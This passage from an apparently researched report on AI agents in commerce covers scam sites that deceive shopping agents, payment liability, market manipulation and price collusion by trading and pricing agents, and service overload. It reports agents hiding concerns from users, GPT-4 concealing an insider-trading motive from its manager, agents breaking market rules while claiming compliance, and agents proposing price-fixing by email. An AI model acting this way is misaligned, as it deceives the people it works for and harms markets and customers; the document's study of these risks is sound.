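Amazon's comparison of Comet with a food delivery app is not very convincing, because a delivery app is an intermediary between the restaurant and the diner, whereas Comet's user orders from her own Amazon account and remains Amazon's customer. A friend who borrows her login to do her shopping seems a closer comparison. Amazon's case for disclosure is stronger, because a shop that takes the final click as the customer's agreement needs to know if an agent clicked. But a site can also use that disclosure to block the agent. Perplexity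 declined to use an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block its assistant, and other developers will have the same incentive as long as sites block every agent that identifies itself.

### Agents on scam websites

A customer's permission can expose her to fraud, because a fraudulent site may deceive her agent into making the kind of payment she allowed. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They collected about 88,000 web addresses that people had reported as scams, recovered copies of some of the pages, and rebuilt 363 of the sites as working replicas in 26 languages. The replicas included fake shops, investment platforms and rental listings.

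Each agent received an ordinary request, such as booking a rental, and started on the replica. The site always showed a warning sign before the final step, such as making a payment or submitting a password. The researchers counted an agent as deceived if it took that step, even if it also warned the user. They also built 53 honest sites in the same way to check that agents were not avoiding scams simply by refusing everything.

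| Model | Deceived on scam sites | Completed the task on honest sites | Identified scam sites when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 94% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 100% | 88% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 96% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 100% | 98% |

The agents went ahead with 28% of the scams that involved a payment, but only 2% of those that requested passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. A likely reason for the difference is that an unexpected request for a password is suspicious in almost any task, while a shopping agent has to make payments to do its job. Agents paid in 22% of runs even when the money was going to a private individual.

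In 45% of the runs in which a scam succeeded, the agent mentioned a specific risk before taking the final step. One agent paid 200 roubles to withdraw a bonus of 100 roubles. Another questioned a $150 deposit to a private landlord but then sent it, although the site stated that the deposit would not count towards the rent. When Wu and colleagues asked the same models directly whether each site was a scam, the models identified 95% of the sites that had deceived them. The phone agents discussed earlier likewise carried out tasks that they could recognise as harmful.

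When deceived agents expressed a concern, they usually gave the user's request as their reason for continuing. Some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. Agents that stopped often said that the same request did not cover the site's terms. The four-ticket problem is therefore partly one of interpretation, since it is unclear from "book this flat for up to $500" whether the customer would pay a stranger a nonrefundable deposit.

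A user who watches the agent's messages may not see the warning in time. The researchers could compare the model's reasoning with its messages in 220 deceived runs, and in 164 of these the model raised its concern in its reasoning but not in its messages. The agents also took a median of only two actions between the appearance of the warning sign and the final step. They visited the site's terms, reviews, contact or "About" page in only 13 of 492 deceived runs.

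One added sentence helped more than anything else. On three of the models, a note that some websites may be scams, with advice to check before paying, reduced deception by 24 percentage points. It also reduced completed tasks on honest sites by three points. Suppose a share q of the sites an agent visits are scams, each successful scam costs the user L, and each honest purchase that fails costs her h in inconvenience. The warning is worth adding if

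$$0.24\,qL > 0.03\,(1-q)\,h$$

If L is $150 and h is $2, this holds when more than about one site in 600 is a scam. The threshold depends on invented costs, but for large payments the warning is probably worth adding even if scams are very rare. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible changed almost nothing, so it is unlikely that they paid just because they thought it was a test.

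These rates do not show how often agents fall for scams in everyday use. The sites cover many kinds of fraud, but not in the proportions that shoppers encounter. The test also began after the agent had reached the site, so search engines and browsers could not block it first. Wu and colleagues did not test people for comparison. Several of the models belong to their developers' cheaper and faster lines, and stronger ones may do better. On the other hand, the researchers made sure that a warning sign was visible, adding one themselves on about half the sites, while fake shops outside the test may look ordinary.

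### Recording consent in advance

Visa and Mastercard announced payment schemes for agents in April 2025, and Google published its Agent Payments Protocol that September. In the card networks' schemes, the agent receives a token that replaces the card number and works only for that agent. The customer confirms her identity during setup, for example with a fingerprint, and can limit what the agent spends. She has one less reason to hand over her card details, and a thief can do less with a stolen token than with a card number.

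Google's protocol adds mandates, which are records that the customer signs cryptographically. If she is present, she signs the finished basket. If she wants the agent to buy something later without her, she signs conditions in advance, such as one ticket for at most $90 before Friday. A system that enforces such limits approves a purchase of amount x at time t only if

$$x \le m, \qquad S + x \le M, \qquad t \le T$$

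where m is the limit for one purchase, S is what the agent has already spent, M is the total limit and T is the deadline. With m set at $90, the system rejects an order for four tickets at $320. But it would approve four separate orders at $80 each unless the customer had also set M. With both limits at $90, it rejects the second order, because $80 + $80 is more than $90.

A signed basket would also help against a customer who falsely blames his agent. If he signed for four tickets, he can hardly claim that he wanted one. A signature given in advance for "concert tickets up to $400" is much less useful, because four tickets for $320 meet those conditions whether or not he asked for them.

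The signature shows that somebody used the customer's device to approve a particular record. A partner who knows her passcode could perhaps have signed it. The signature doesn't show that she read the record, that the agent turned her spoken request into the right conditions, or that the merchant is honest. A fake shop that charges $80 for a ticket complies with every limit above. Spending limits reduce the loss, but somebody still has to decide who bears it.

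### Who bears the loss

Payment law mostly distinguishes authorised from unauthorised payments. It has no separate category for payments by an agent that exceeds its instructions, so banks and courts have to apply rules about people to the purchase of the four tickets.

| What happened | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses the customer's card | She pays at most $50 on a credit card. On a debit card she may pay more if she reports it late | She pays at most £35, and normally nothing for an online purchase | She pays at most €50 |
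| Her agent exceeds its instructions | Probably she pays | Unsettled, but the bank must prove that she consented | Unsettled, but the bank must prove that she consented |
| Her agent pays a fake shop by card | She can usually dispute the charge because the goods never arrived | The same, and her credit card company is also liable for items over £100 and up to £30,000 | She can usually dispute the charge under card network rules |
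| Her agent sends a bank transfer to a scammer | Usually she pays | Usually the two banks share a refund of up to £85,000 | Usually she pays |

The limits in the first row do not protect customers who were dishonest or, in most cases, grossly careless. A UK or EU bank might argue that a customer who shared her banking password with an agent, against the bank's rules, was grossly careless. Her position would be stronger if she had used a token from an official scheme.

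For debit cards and bank accounts in the United States, Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers transfers by another person who lacked "actual authority". It excludes transfers by anyone the customer gave her card or access code to, until she tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. If a court treats the agent as her tool, as the Ninth Circuit did under a different law, she made the transfer herself. If it treats the developer as the person who made the transfer, she gave the developer her access. Her claim probably fails either way, although she could argue that Congress did not have in mind software that misinterprets its owner's instructions. The credit card rules also exclude payments by someone with apparent authority, so the comparison with the human assistant would probably count against her there too.

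Under UK law, the question is whether the payer consented in the form she had agreed with her bank. If she approved a $320 payment in her banking app, she probably did, even if she was not paying attention. If the agent used stored card details without asking her to approve the payment, the bank's record of the transaction is not necessarily enough to prove consent. EU rules are similar. This helps customers who did not consent to a purchase, but also those who lie about whether they did.

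Since October 2024, UK banks have had to refund most consumers whom a fraudster deceives into sending money by bank transfer. If a customer's agent made the transfer, the bank might argue that the fraudster deceived only the agent, which raises the old question of whether a machine can be deceived. The customer should probably still get her refund, because the fraudster took her money by the same lie. But a bank can refuse a customer who ignored its warnings through gross negligence, and it isn't clear whether she has ignored a warning that only her agent saw. In the EU, a regulation that negotiators agreed in November 2025 will require refunds for some people tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank, but its rules do not apply yet.

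When a customer gets her money back for a card purchase, the bank that issued the card often recovers it from the merchant. If she confirmed the payment with the bank, the bank usually bears the loss from fraud instead. A ticket site that receives an order from an agent therefore has good reason to ask for that confirmation, even though each extra step drives away some honest customers.

None of these rules automatically makes the agent's developer pay, although the developer is usually best placed to stop an agent from buying four tickets. The customer, bank or merchant would have to bring a separate claim for breach of contract or negligence, which is rarely worth the trouble for $240. A developer could promise to refund purchases that its records show were outside the user's instructions. This would give it a reason to reduce such mistakes, and it could use the records to detect at least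 the more careless false claims.

### Card testing and false refunds

There is little public evidence that agents carry out card testing, which is unsurprising since scripts already do it well. In the closest documented case, the stolen-card store described earlier, ordinary programs checked the cards.

Refund abuse suits agents better, because it often consists of a conversation with customer service, and sellers may refund a small sum to avoid an argument. However, no public case seems to show agents making false refund claims on a large scale. A more immediate concern is that agents may lie without being told to. Like the phone agent that lied to a doctor, an agent told to "get my money back" might invent a fault in the goods, and an honest customer could then receive a refund for a false claim she never saw.

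## Manipulating market prices

Some brokers now let customers' agents place and cancel orders for shares, and shops can use agents to set their prices. An agent's mistake or lie in either job can hurt people it never deals with, because everyone in a market relies on the same prices.

### Manipulation and its innocent lookalikes

A stock exchange publishes an order book, a list of the orders waiting to be filled. Traders study it for signs of where the price is heading, so a false order can mislead them as effectively as a false statement.

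| Practice | What happens | What it can look like |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A trader places orders he intends to cancel, so that others misread supply or demand | A trader cancels an honest order because the price has moved |
| Wash trading | A trader buys from himself or a partner to make a share look popular | Two of a trader's orders meet by accident |
| Pump and dump | The owner of some shares spreads false or exaggerated claims about them, then sells at the higher price | An owner praises a company she believes in and later sells |
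| Collusion | Competitors agree on their prices or divide customers between them | Competitors watch and match each other's prices without agreeing to |

Hard bargaining is different from all of these. A car buyer who falsely threatens to walk away is bluffing only the dealer, who can call the bluff. He sends no false signal to other buyers and makes no agreement with them. An agent that haggles relentlessly for one customer is doing the same. But if the agents of five buyers agreed never to offer more than $9,000, they would be colluding.

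Traders can also act alike without manipulating the market. When a drug company announces that a trial has failed, thousands of people sell its shares within seconds and the price collapses, but nobody has misled anyone.

### Intent and effect

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans spoofing in American futures markets and defines it as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. In 2013 the futures regulator, the CFTC, advised that recklessness is not enough to violate the ban. Cancelled orders alone are weak evidence of that intent, because honest traders cancel many of theirs. In 2015 a Chicago jury convicted Michael Coscia in the first criminal case under the ban. The programmer who had written his trading software testified that Coscia had asked him for orders that would act as decoys.

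A user might never have such a conversation with an agent. Suppose a woman tells her agent to make as much money as it can from wheat futures, and the agent finds that placing large orders and withdrawing them seconds later moves the price in its favour. This is plausible: *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) describes an earlier simulation in which a learning program with no language model discovered spoofing by maximising profit. The woman never intended to cancel any orders, so she has probably not broken the spoofing ban unless she found out and let the agent continue. A borrower can be liable for fraud if he knows that his agent's figures might be false, but under the CFTC's guidance, knowing that her agent might spoof would not be enough to make the woman liable for spoofing.

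Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation also covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. A regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to mislead. The person who placed the order has a defence if she had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts. The wheat orders would probably count as manipulation under this rule, and the woman could face a fine. A criminal conviction is less likely, because the EU's separate directive on criminal penalties requires member states to punish only intentional manipulation.

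The effects-based rule suits agents better in one respect, because it gives users a reason to check what their agents do. But it is harsher on honest users whose agents behave in ways they could hardly have foreseen. The practical difference between this rule and one based on intent may be smaller than it looks, because American regulators can also penalise a trading firm for failing to supervise its systems, without proving that anyone intended to spoof.

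An agent often writes down its reasons, but these may not be a good substitute for the programmer's testimony. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, concludes that these explanations are claims to test, because agents have hidden or misstated why they traded. In one experiment, GPT-4 received an insider tip, traded on it in most runs and usually concealed the reason from its manager.

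### Agents that trade with themselves

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose et al., 2026) measured how often agents with legitimate tasks set off manipulation alarms in 1,680 sessions on a simulated exchange. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 was the agent in 1,440 sessions and its Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 240. In half the sessions, the agent had to buy a fixed quantity at low cost. In the other half, it was a market maker, a trader who offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. Every minute for 12 minutes, the model received the order book, its own open orders and its completed trades, and replied with new orders. Software then searched the orders for three patterns that resemble spoofing, and for self-matches, in which the same account is both buyer and seller.

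Every alert was a self-match during market making. An agent can trade with itself this way without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose it offers to sell ten shares at $101. A minute later the market rises, so the agent decides that the shares are worth more and offers to buy ten at $102, but it leaves the old order in place. The exchange gives the buyer the cheapest available shares, which are the agent's own. The agent pays itself $101 a share and gains nothing, but other traders see ten shares change hands. A wash trader could send the same two orders to create a false impression of trading activity.

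| Sonnet 5.5 as market maker | Sessions with a self-match | Average quantity both bought and sold |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 10 of 30 | 22.9 lots |
| Task and a one-sentence reminder about conduct | 2 of 30 | 20.4 lots |
| Task and order checks | 0 of 30 | 18.1 lots |
| Task, reminder and order checks | 0 of 30 | 18.7 lots |

The order checks were ordinary software that examined each order before it reached the exchange. They rejected any order that would have traded with another of the agent's orders, which guaranteed the zeros. The zeros therefore do not show that the agent had become more careful, and it still attempted 16 such orders. Averaged over both prompts, the checks reduced Sonnet's two-sided trading by about 15%.

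Most of that cost probably came from a separate limit on how many price levels the agent could use at once, rather than from blocking self-matches. Of the 89 orders that the checks rejected, 63 broke that limit. A check that blocked only self-matches would very likely cost less, and many exchanges already offer one.

The reminder had no detectable effect on how much Sonnet traded, since the drop from 22.9 to 20.4 lots could be chance. It was less useful for Haiku, which traded with itself in only three of 240 unchecked market-making sessions. Haiku traded 2.8 fewer lots with the reminder and had no detectable reduction in alerts, so a sentence that helps one model can make another worse at its job.

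Wash trading requires intent under American law, so an accidental self-match does not qualify. FINRA, which supervises American brokers, generally treats unintentional self-matches as genuine trades, but its members must have procedures to prevent a pattern of them from a single algorithm. Self-matches in a third of sessions would look like a pattern. A firm that knew of this result and still ran the agent without checks would find it hard to argue that later self-matches were unintentional.

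Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet to design manipulative trading. The prompt described the simulator, the surveillance rules and the aim of profiting without triggering them. Sonnet refused in all 240 rounds, saying that the task amounted to designing spoofing that would evade surveillance, and offered to help with detection instead. This is encouraging, but all the rounds used the same basic prompt, so they are much weaker evidence than refusals of 240 different requests would be. The prompt also made the purpose obvious, and Nandi and colleagues did not try rewording it. In the phone and computer tests, agents were much more likely to carry out a harmful task when the instruction sounded ordinary.

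### Knowing a rule and following it

Agents also break simpler market rules that their prompts spell out. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had models trade in a simulation with rules such as a limit on daily price changes and a ban on reselling shares bought the same day. On average, 8.0% of GPT-6 Astra's orders broke a market rule, compared with 11.5% for Claude Fable and 11.8% for Kimi K3. Some of these breaches were hard to avoid because the prompt left out details the agent needed, such as how many of its shares it had bought that day.

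Other orders are harder to excuse. An older DeepSeek model noted that a share had risen 15.4%, well beyond the 10% daily limit, then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and stated that the order complied with all the rules. The simulated exchange rejected it. Rejection rates also varied with the agent's assigned personality. Rejections for any reason made up 14.6% of Astra's orders when it was prompted to trade aggressively and 3.2% when it was prompted to be conservative. The two groups faced different price paths, so personality may not explain the whole difference.

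These breaches suggest that telling an agent not to manipulate prices will be less reliable than checking its orders, although the breaches themselves were not manipulation. A second model can do the checking, but a trader's explanation may mislead it. When Luo and colleagues showed Claude Fable the explanation along with the order, it became more likely to approve orders that the exchange had rejected. It made this error less often when it was told to check the rules explicitly.

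### A trader that learned to post

A spoofer misleads people through the order book, while someone running a pump and dump needs words, which language models produce cheaply. Byrd simulated a trader with access to social media, using historical orders for eight shares and one fund. About every 30 seconds, a learning program chose how much the trader would buy or sell and picked a sentiment score between −1 and 1. Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta, then wrote a post to match the score. For the highest score, for example, the prompt described Llama as feeling extremely positive about the share.

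A second trader read a sample of recent posts about once a minute. Other software classified each post as positive, neutral or negative, and the trader bought or sold based on the prevailing sentiment. The learning program's only goal was profit, and it had no information about what its sentiment score did. It learned by trial and error to choose scores that led the second trader to trade in its favour. Its average profit per run rose from about $533 without posts to $803 with them, and the second trader's losses grew by 14%.

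The language model wrote the posts but did not decide whether they praised or criticised a share, and it received no information about the profits. It may not have been necessary, because the second trader's software reduced each post to one of three labels, and a few stock phrases might have worked as well. The experiment is good evidence that a program maximising profit can discover manipulation when given a way to publish, but not that language models tend to manipulate markets. An agent built on a current model could both choose the message and write it, but Byrd did not test one.

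The size of the gain is also uncertain. Results varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation above $1,300 for seven of the nine securities. Byrd measured the profit on the same hour of market data that the program had trained on, which usually makes a trading strategy look more profitable than it is. The second trader also could not learn from its losses. A person who lost money by following an account's advice would probably stop following it at some point, though many real pump-and-dump schemes have made money before that happened.

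Manipulators can also aim such posts at agents. In one study that Ren and colleagues describe in their survey, researchers generated fake financial news and adjusted it based on how a trading agent reacted. The agent considered 69% of the fake items in its decisions, and 26.7% changed a trade. Fake news might therefore lead an honest investor's agent to buy an asset and help push up its price before somebody else sells.

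### High prices without an agreement

The prices of ordinary goods raise a different problem, because sellers can keep them high without lying to anyone. A model from economics shows how. Suppose two shops sell similar products that each cost $1 to make, and shop i sells

$$q_i = 100 \cdot \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

units per period, where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. A shop sells more if it lowers its price or if its rival raises theirs. The competitive price, at which neither shop can gain by changing its own price alone, is $1.47, and each shop then earns $22.29 per period. A single owner of both shops would charge $1.92 and earn $33.75 from each.

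If both shops charge $1.92, either can cut its price to about $1.66 and earn roughly $41 in that period, about $7 more than if it hadn't. But if the other shop responds by charging the competitive price, and the first has to do the same, each earns about $11 less per period than when both charged $1.92, so one such period is enough to cancel the gain. Two shops that expect each other to retaliate may therefore both stay at $1.92, even if they have never communicated.

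Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices for two such shops over 300 periods. Each model saw both shops' past prices and its own sales, and could leave notes for itself, but the two could not exchange messages. Fish and colleagues told each model to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. They tried two versions of the instructions, and GPT-4's prices settled above the competitive level under both. Prices rose less when the instructions included a reminder that the cheaper shop usually sells more. When the instructions only repeated that profit came first, profits came close to what a single owner of both shops would earn.

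The reason may lie in the models' notes, some of which contained warnings against starting a price war. To test whether this mattered, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced the model's notes with one of these warnings. The next price was on average about 4 cents higher than in the original run. Notes in favour of undercutting lowered it by about the same amount.

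Newer models still price above the competitive level to some extent. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was $1.79, and profits were a little under halfway between the competitive and single-owner levels.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, object that a high price alone does not show collusion, because an agent may misunderstand its market or settle on a round number. They therefore copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and compared the other agent's behavior in the copy and the original. GPT-5.2 matched the full cut, while a seller who cared only about the current period would have matched about a third of it. None of the other language models they tested without special training or instructions punished a cut, although some wrote about price wars. GPT-5.2 does seem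 to retaliate, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level.

The best way to bring prices down may depend on why agents keep them high. If agents do so to avoid retaliation, hiding rivals' prices from them might help. If they misunderstand the market, better information might help more, and their owners would also want to fix the problem.

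The way a shop sets up its agent can matter as much as the model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies shops that sell identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets every customer and competition should push prices down almost to cost. Agents that saw the full history of both shops' prices and set a new price every period could keep prices high. Agents that instead received a summary of their own results every 25 periods, and replied with a range of prices for software to draw from, moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. A regulator who examined only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

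Instructions can also reduce prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), telling agents not to collude brought prices down to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to cost and below the competitive level. A seller has little reason to add an instruction that removes nearly all its profit. Differences between the agents in these experiments also weakened their tendency to keep prices high. Most experiments involve just two sellers, often running the same model, so they probably overstate how high agents would keep prices in a market with ten different sellers.

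Some evidence comes from real markets, but it concerns older software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites research finding that where two German petrol stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Higher margins presumably harm drivers just as much with or without an agreement between the stations, but competition law treats the two cases very differently.

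### When agents do agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, requires an agreement between separate parties. In 1993 the US Supreme Court said it was "not in itself unlawful" for a few firms to come to share high prices without an agreement. EU law also covers looser forms of coordination, but it too lets firms adapt independently to what their competitors do. This is partly because a court could hardly order a petrol station owner to ignore the prices she can see across the road. So if two shops independently adopt agents that both learn to charge the same high price, customers pay more, possibly without anyone having broken the law.

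Agents that can write to each other may quickly collude on prices. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three agents that could communicate while setting prices agreed to keep their prices at 15 and "avoid any unnecessary competition". They kept to this agreement until the simulation ended.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer simulation, in which agents owned competing vending machines at the same location for a year. They could email each other, and their instructions neither encouraged nor forbade collusion. In one email, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 told a competitor that several owners had been discussing "coordinating pricing to keep margins healthy for everyone". It proposed $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and offered to share supplier contacts.

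A classifier judged that 12.6% of the 2,583 emails contained a false claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. False claims were the most common of the four. Agents were more likely to send such an email when they were short of stock or had just received one. More capable models did not behave noticeably worse. Li and colleagues counted a proposal as collusion whether or not the recipient accepted it, so their figures do not show how often the agents fixed prices.

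A proposal to fix prices that a competitor rejects is not an agreement under the Sherman Act, although the US Federal Trade Commission can treat an invitation to collude as an unfair method of competition. If one company's agent makes the proposal by email and a competitor's agent accepts, it is less clear whether the two owners have agreed to anything when neither has read the emails. A company can be guilty of price-fixing by a sales manager who hid it from the board, and courts might take the same view of an agent that the company authorised to negotiate. But courts do not have to accept that two programs can form an agreement as two people can.

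American prosecutors have signalled that they will not accept ignorance as an excuse. In May 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that a company cannot have a serious compliance programme if nobody there understands its pricing technology. In remarks that Fish and colleagues quote, he added that "'The model did it' is not compliance." His speech was not a ruling, but it gives companies a good reason to keep their agents' emails and check them for proposals like the one about vending machines. An owner who reads such an email and then follows the plan cannot claim that the software acted alone.

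### Many copies of one model

Agents might also move prices together without communicating or even detecting each other. If millions of investors use agents built on a few models, the agents may respond to the same news in the same way. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) point out in *The Agentic Regulator* that financial firms already depend heavily on a few outside suppliers for their models.

Even a weak tendency to act alike can have a large effect. Suppose N agents each buy or sell 100 shares, with equal probability. If the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ, the typical imbalance between buying and selling, measured by its standard deviation, is

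$$100\sqrt{N\,(1 + (N-1)\rho)}$$

When 1,000 agents trade independently, most of their buying and selling cancels out, leaving an imbalance of about 3,200 shares. If their trades have a correlation of only 0.1, the imbalance is about 32,000 shares.

This would not necessarily be harmful. If all the agents correctly conclude that a company is in trouble, their selling brings its share price to the right level sooner. It could do harm if the agents share a mistake, such as believing the same false report, or if they keep selling after the price has fallen below any sensible value. How much harm it does also depends on whether enough other investors with different views are ready to buy.

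Experiments have not settled how alike agents are. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran markets in which 20 copies of one model traded a single stock. Each period, a share paid an average dividend of 0.7 and cash earned 5% interest, so a share was worth 0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14, and anyone still holding shares at the end received 14 for each. Human traders in the same experiment often push the price far above 14 before it crashes. Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o kept the price close to 14, while copies of GPT-3.5 and Grok-2 drove it well above 14, though not nearly as far as people did.

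The agents' strategies were less varied than those of humans, which supports the worry about herding. But similar agents often produced a calmer market, because they had all correctly calculated the share's value. One of the three markets that mixed six models still produced a bubble. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and few real shares can be valued with a single division, as these could.

The more recent studies that Ren and colleagues review also have mixed results. In experiments at the Federal Reserve, agents herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. In another study, models largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even a fake one. These findings are compatible, because an agent may give little weight to other traders' actions but still rely on a document it reads. If thousands of agents read the same document, they could still make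 the same trade.

Evidence is mixed on how similarly trading agents would behave. Most models in one study preferred technology companies and large firms, so switching models may add less variety than investors expect. However, leading models repeated their own decisions on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time. This inconsistency makes auditing harder, but it would also make a perfectly synchronised sell-off less likely. Users also give their agents different goals and amounts of money. Few studies have observed agents trading together in a live market, and Ren and colleagues found none that applied the standard measures of herding to such a market.

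Regulators take the risk seriously but treat it mainly as a possibility. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that widespread use of similar models could lead firms to take similar positions and react in the same way during a crisis. It added that a trading model might learn to profit from market stress and act to make such stress more likely. That October the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, reported that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring how financial firms use AI.

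Current rules do more to assign responsibility than to prevent herding. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, holds a trading firm fully responsible for algorithms it buys from others. American bank regulators replaced their guidance on the risks of financial models in April 2026, but the new version excluded generative AI and agents because the technology was new and changing quickly. Either approach could miss a group of firms that each test their own agent properly but all choose the same model. To detect this, a regulator would need to compare agents across firms, for example by giving them the same simulated bad news and measuring how many try to sell.

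### Enforcement

In the best-known manipulation cases involving software, ordinary programs carried out a person's plan. Coscia's program placed orders according to instructions he had given his programmer. In another American case, David Topkins pleaded guilty in 2015 to agreeing with other sellers to fix the prices of posters on Amazon, and he had written code to carry out the agreement. The same laws would very probably cover a person who used an agent in either way, since the person would still have supplied the intent or made the agreement.

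The harder case would be an agent that started manipulating prices without being told to. The review of market conduct by Ren and colleagues describes no enforcement action against the user or developer of a language model agent, for this or any other conduct. But the review covers research papers, so it is weak evidence that there have been no such actions. Investigators might also have trouble building a case. None of the studies in the review recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single trading decision, including what information the agent had, which version of the model was running and whether a person had approved the order.

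## Overloading services with automated requests

Too many requests can stop a website or an office from serving anyone. According to DSHR's Blog (2026), denial of service attacks, which use up a service's capacity, work when it costs the attacker less to consume the victim's resources than it costs the victim to supply them. Language models have made complaints, appeals and bug reports much easier to write, but somebody still has to read them. Most of the recent overload described below comes from that imbalance or from ordinary crawlers. Much less comes from agents using websites, and hardly any from people who wanted a service to fail.

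### Four ways to use up capacity

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a list of automated threats to websites. OWASP's *OAT-015 Denial of Service* covers attacks that target the resources of a site's servers or individual user accounts. F5's *OWASP Automated Threats* describes the same threat and includes "human or financial resources" among those that can run out. OWASP's *OAT-021 Denial of Inventory* covers bots that tie up goods without buying them. Flooding a network is an older form of overload.

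| Form | What runs out | Cheapest tool | What an agent adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding a network | Bandwidth | Simple programs on many hijacked computers | Practically nothing |
| Exhausting a costly function of a site | Processor time or memory, for example through slow searches | A script that repeats one request | A little, since it can use functions nobody wrote a script for |
| Holding stock or bookings without buying | Seats, tables or goods | A script, if the shop is large and its pages rarely change | It can use the different booking pages of many small businesses |
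| Submitting more than staff can handle | Working hours | A language model that writes the text | It can also fill in unfamiliar forms and answer follow-up questions |

In the phone study described earlier, commercial agents cost between 4 and 22 cents per task. A script can send thousands of requests for less than a cent, so using agents to flood a network would waste money. Agents are more useful for overloading staff. If they write 1,000 different letters, an office has to read each one instead of answering them all with a single reply, as it could if the letters were identical.

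Overload is often a side effect. OWASP notes that site owners commonly report heavy misuse as denial of service when the person responsible wanted something else. For example, fraudsters sent California's colleges 1.2 million applications to get student aid, and staff had to deal with them.

### Why an office fails suddenly

Suppose an office can settle μ cases a day and receives λ. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is

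$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

If the office can settle 100 cases a day and 80 arrive, W is 0.05 days, or 24 minutes of an eight-hour day. At 90 arrivals a day the wait doubles, and at 98 it reaches half a day. An increase in arrivals of less than a quarter makes the wait ten times longer because the wait depends on spare capacity, which falls from 20 cases a day to two.

At 100 or more arrivals a day, the backlog has no stable limit. With 110 arrivals, it grows by about ten cases a day, so after 50 working days 500 people are waiting. Even if arrivals then drop back to 80, the office needs another 25 days to catch up.

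The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and independently of each other, that the time each one takes varies a lot, and that the whole office works through one queue like a single very fast clerk. It also assumes that capacity never changes and nobody gives up waiting. Ten clerks who each settle ten cases a day would take longer over a case when the office is quiet, but at 98 arrivals a day the average time from arrival to settlement is about 0.56 days, close to the formula's result. The assumption of independence is less likely to hold, because if thousands of agents respond to the same deadline or news story, their requests arrive together and people wait longer than the formula predicts. Agents that ask for progress updates every morning would add more work when the office is furthest behind.

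Longer cases can strain an office as much as additional cases do. If each case takes 25% longer to read, an office that could handle 100 a day can handle only 80, so if it already receives 80 a day, it has no spare capacity left.

### An attack or a crowd

A service's backlog looks much the same whether somebody is trying to disable the service or a thousand honest people's agents have all applied, complained or appealed. But an attacker wants the service to fail, while honest users want it to answer them. In 2006 an English court made a similar distinction in the case of a teenager who had sent his former employer about five million emails. It held that the owner of an email address consents to receive ordinary messages, but not messages sent to disrupt the system.

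Job applications mostly fit this distinction. A man whose agent applies for 300 jobs wants employers to read his applications, even if he annoys them. If the agent invents a degree for him, that may be fraud, but he still isn't attacking anyone. A rival company would be attacking a recruiter if it sent her applications from 300 invented candidates to waste her time.

Restaurant bookings are harder to classify. Suppose a woman asks her agent to arrange dinner for four on Saturday, and it reserves a table at each of five restaurants so that she can choose later. She doesn't intend to harm the restaurants, but she will use one table at most, and other diners can't have the rest unless she cancels them in time. If the agent never told her about the extra bookings, she has caused the loss without knowing it. A single spare booking does little damage, and many of the acts in the phone tests likewise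 became harmful only through repetition.

In benefit appeals, everyone may be behaving properly. Suppose officials refuse 1,000 claims a day and 8% of those people appeal, which gives the 80 cases in the example. If agents make appeals easier and the share rises to 10%, the appeals office reaches its limit. Each of those people has used a legal right, and some of them would previously have lost money they were entitled to because they found the form too daunting. If many of the extra appeals succeed, the original decisions are at fault.

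### Crawlers and agents at Wikimedia

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has published some of the best measurements. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports significant growth in demand since the start of 2024, especially for the 144 million images, videos and other files on Wikimedia Commons. The foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* puts the increase in bandwidth at 50% and attributes most of it to bots.

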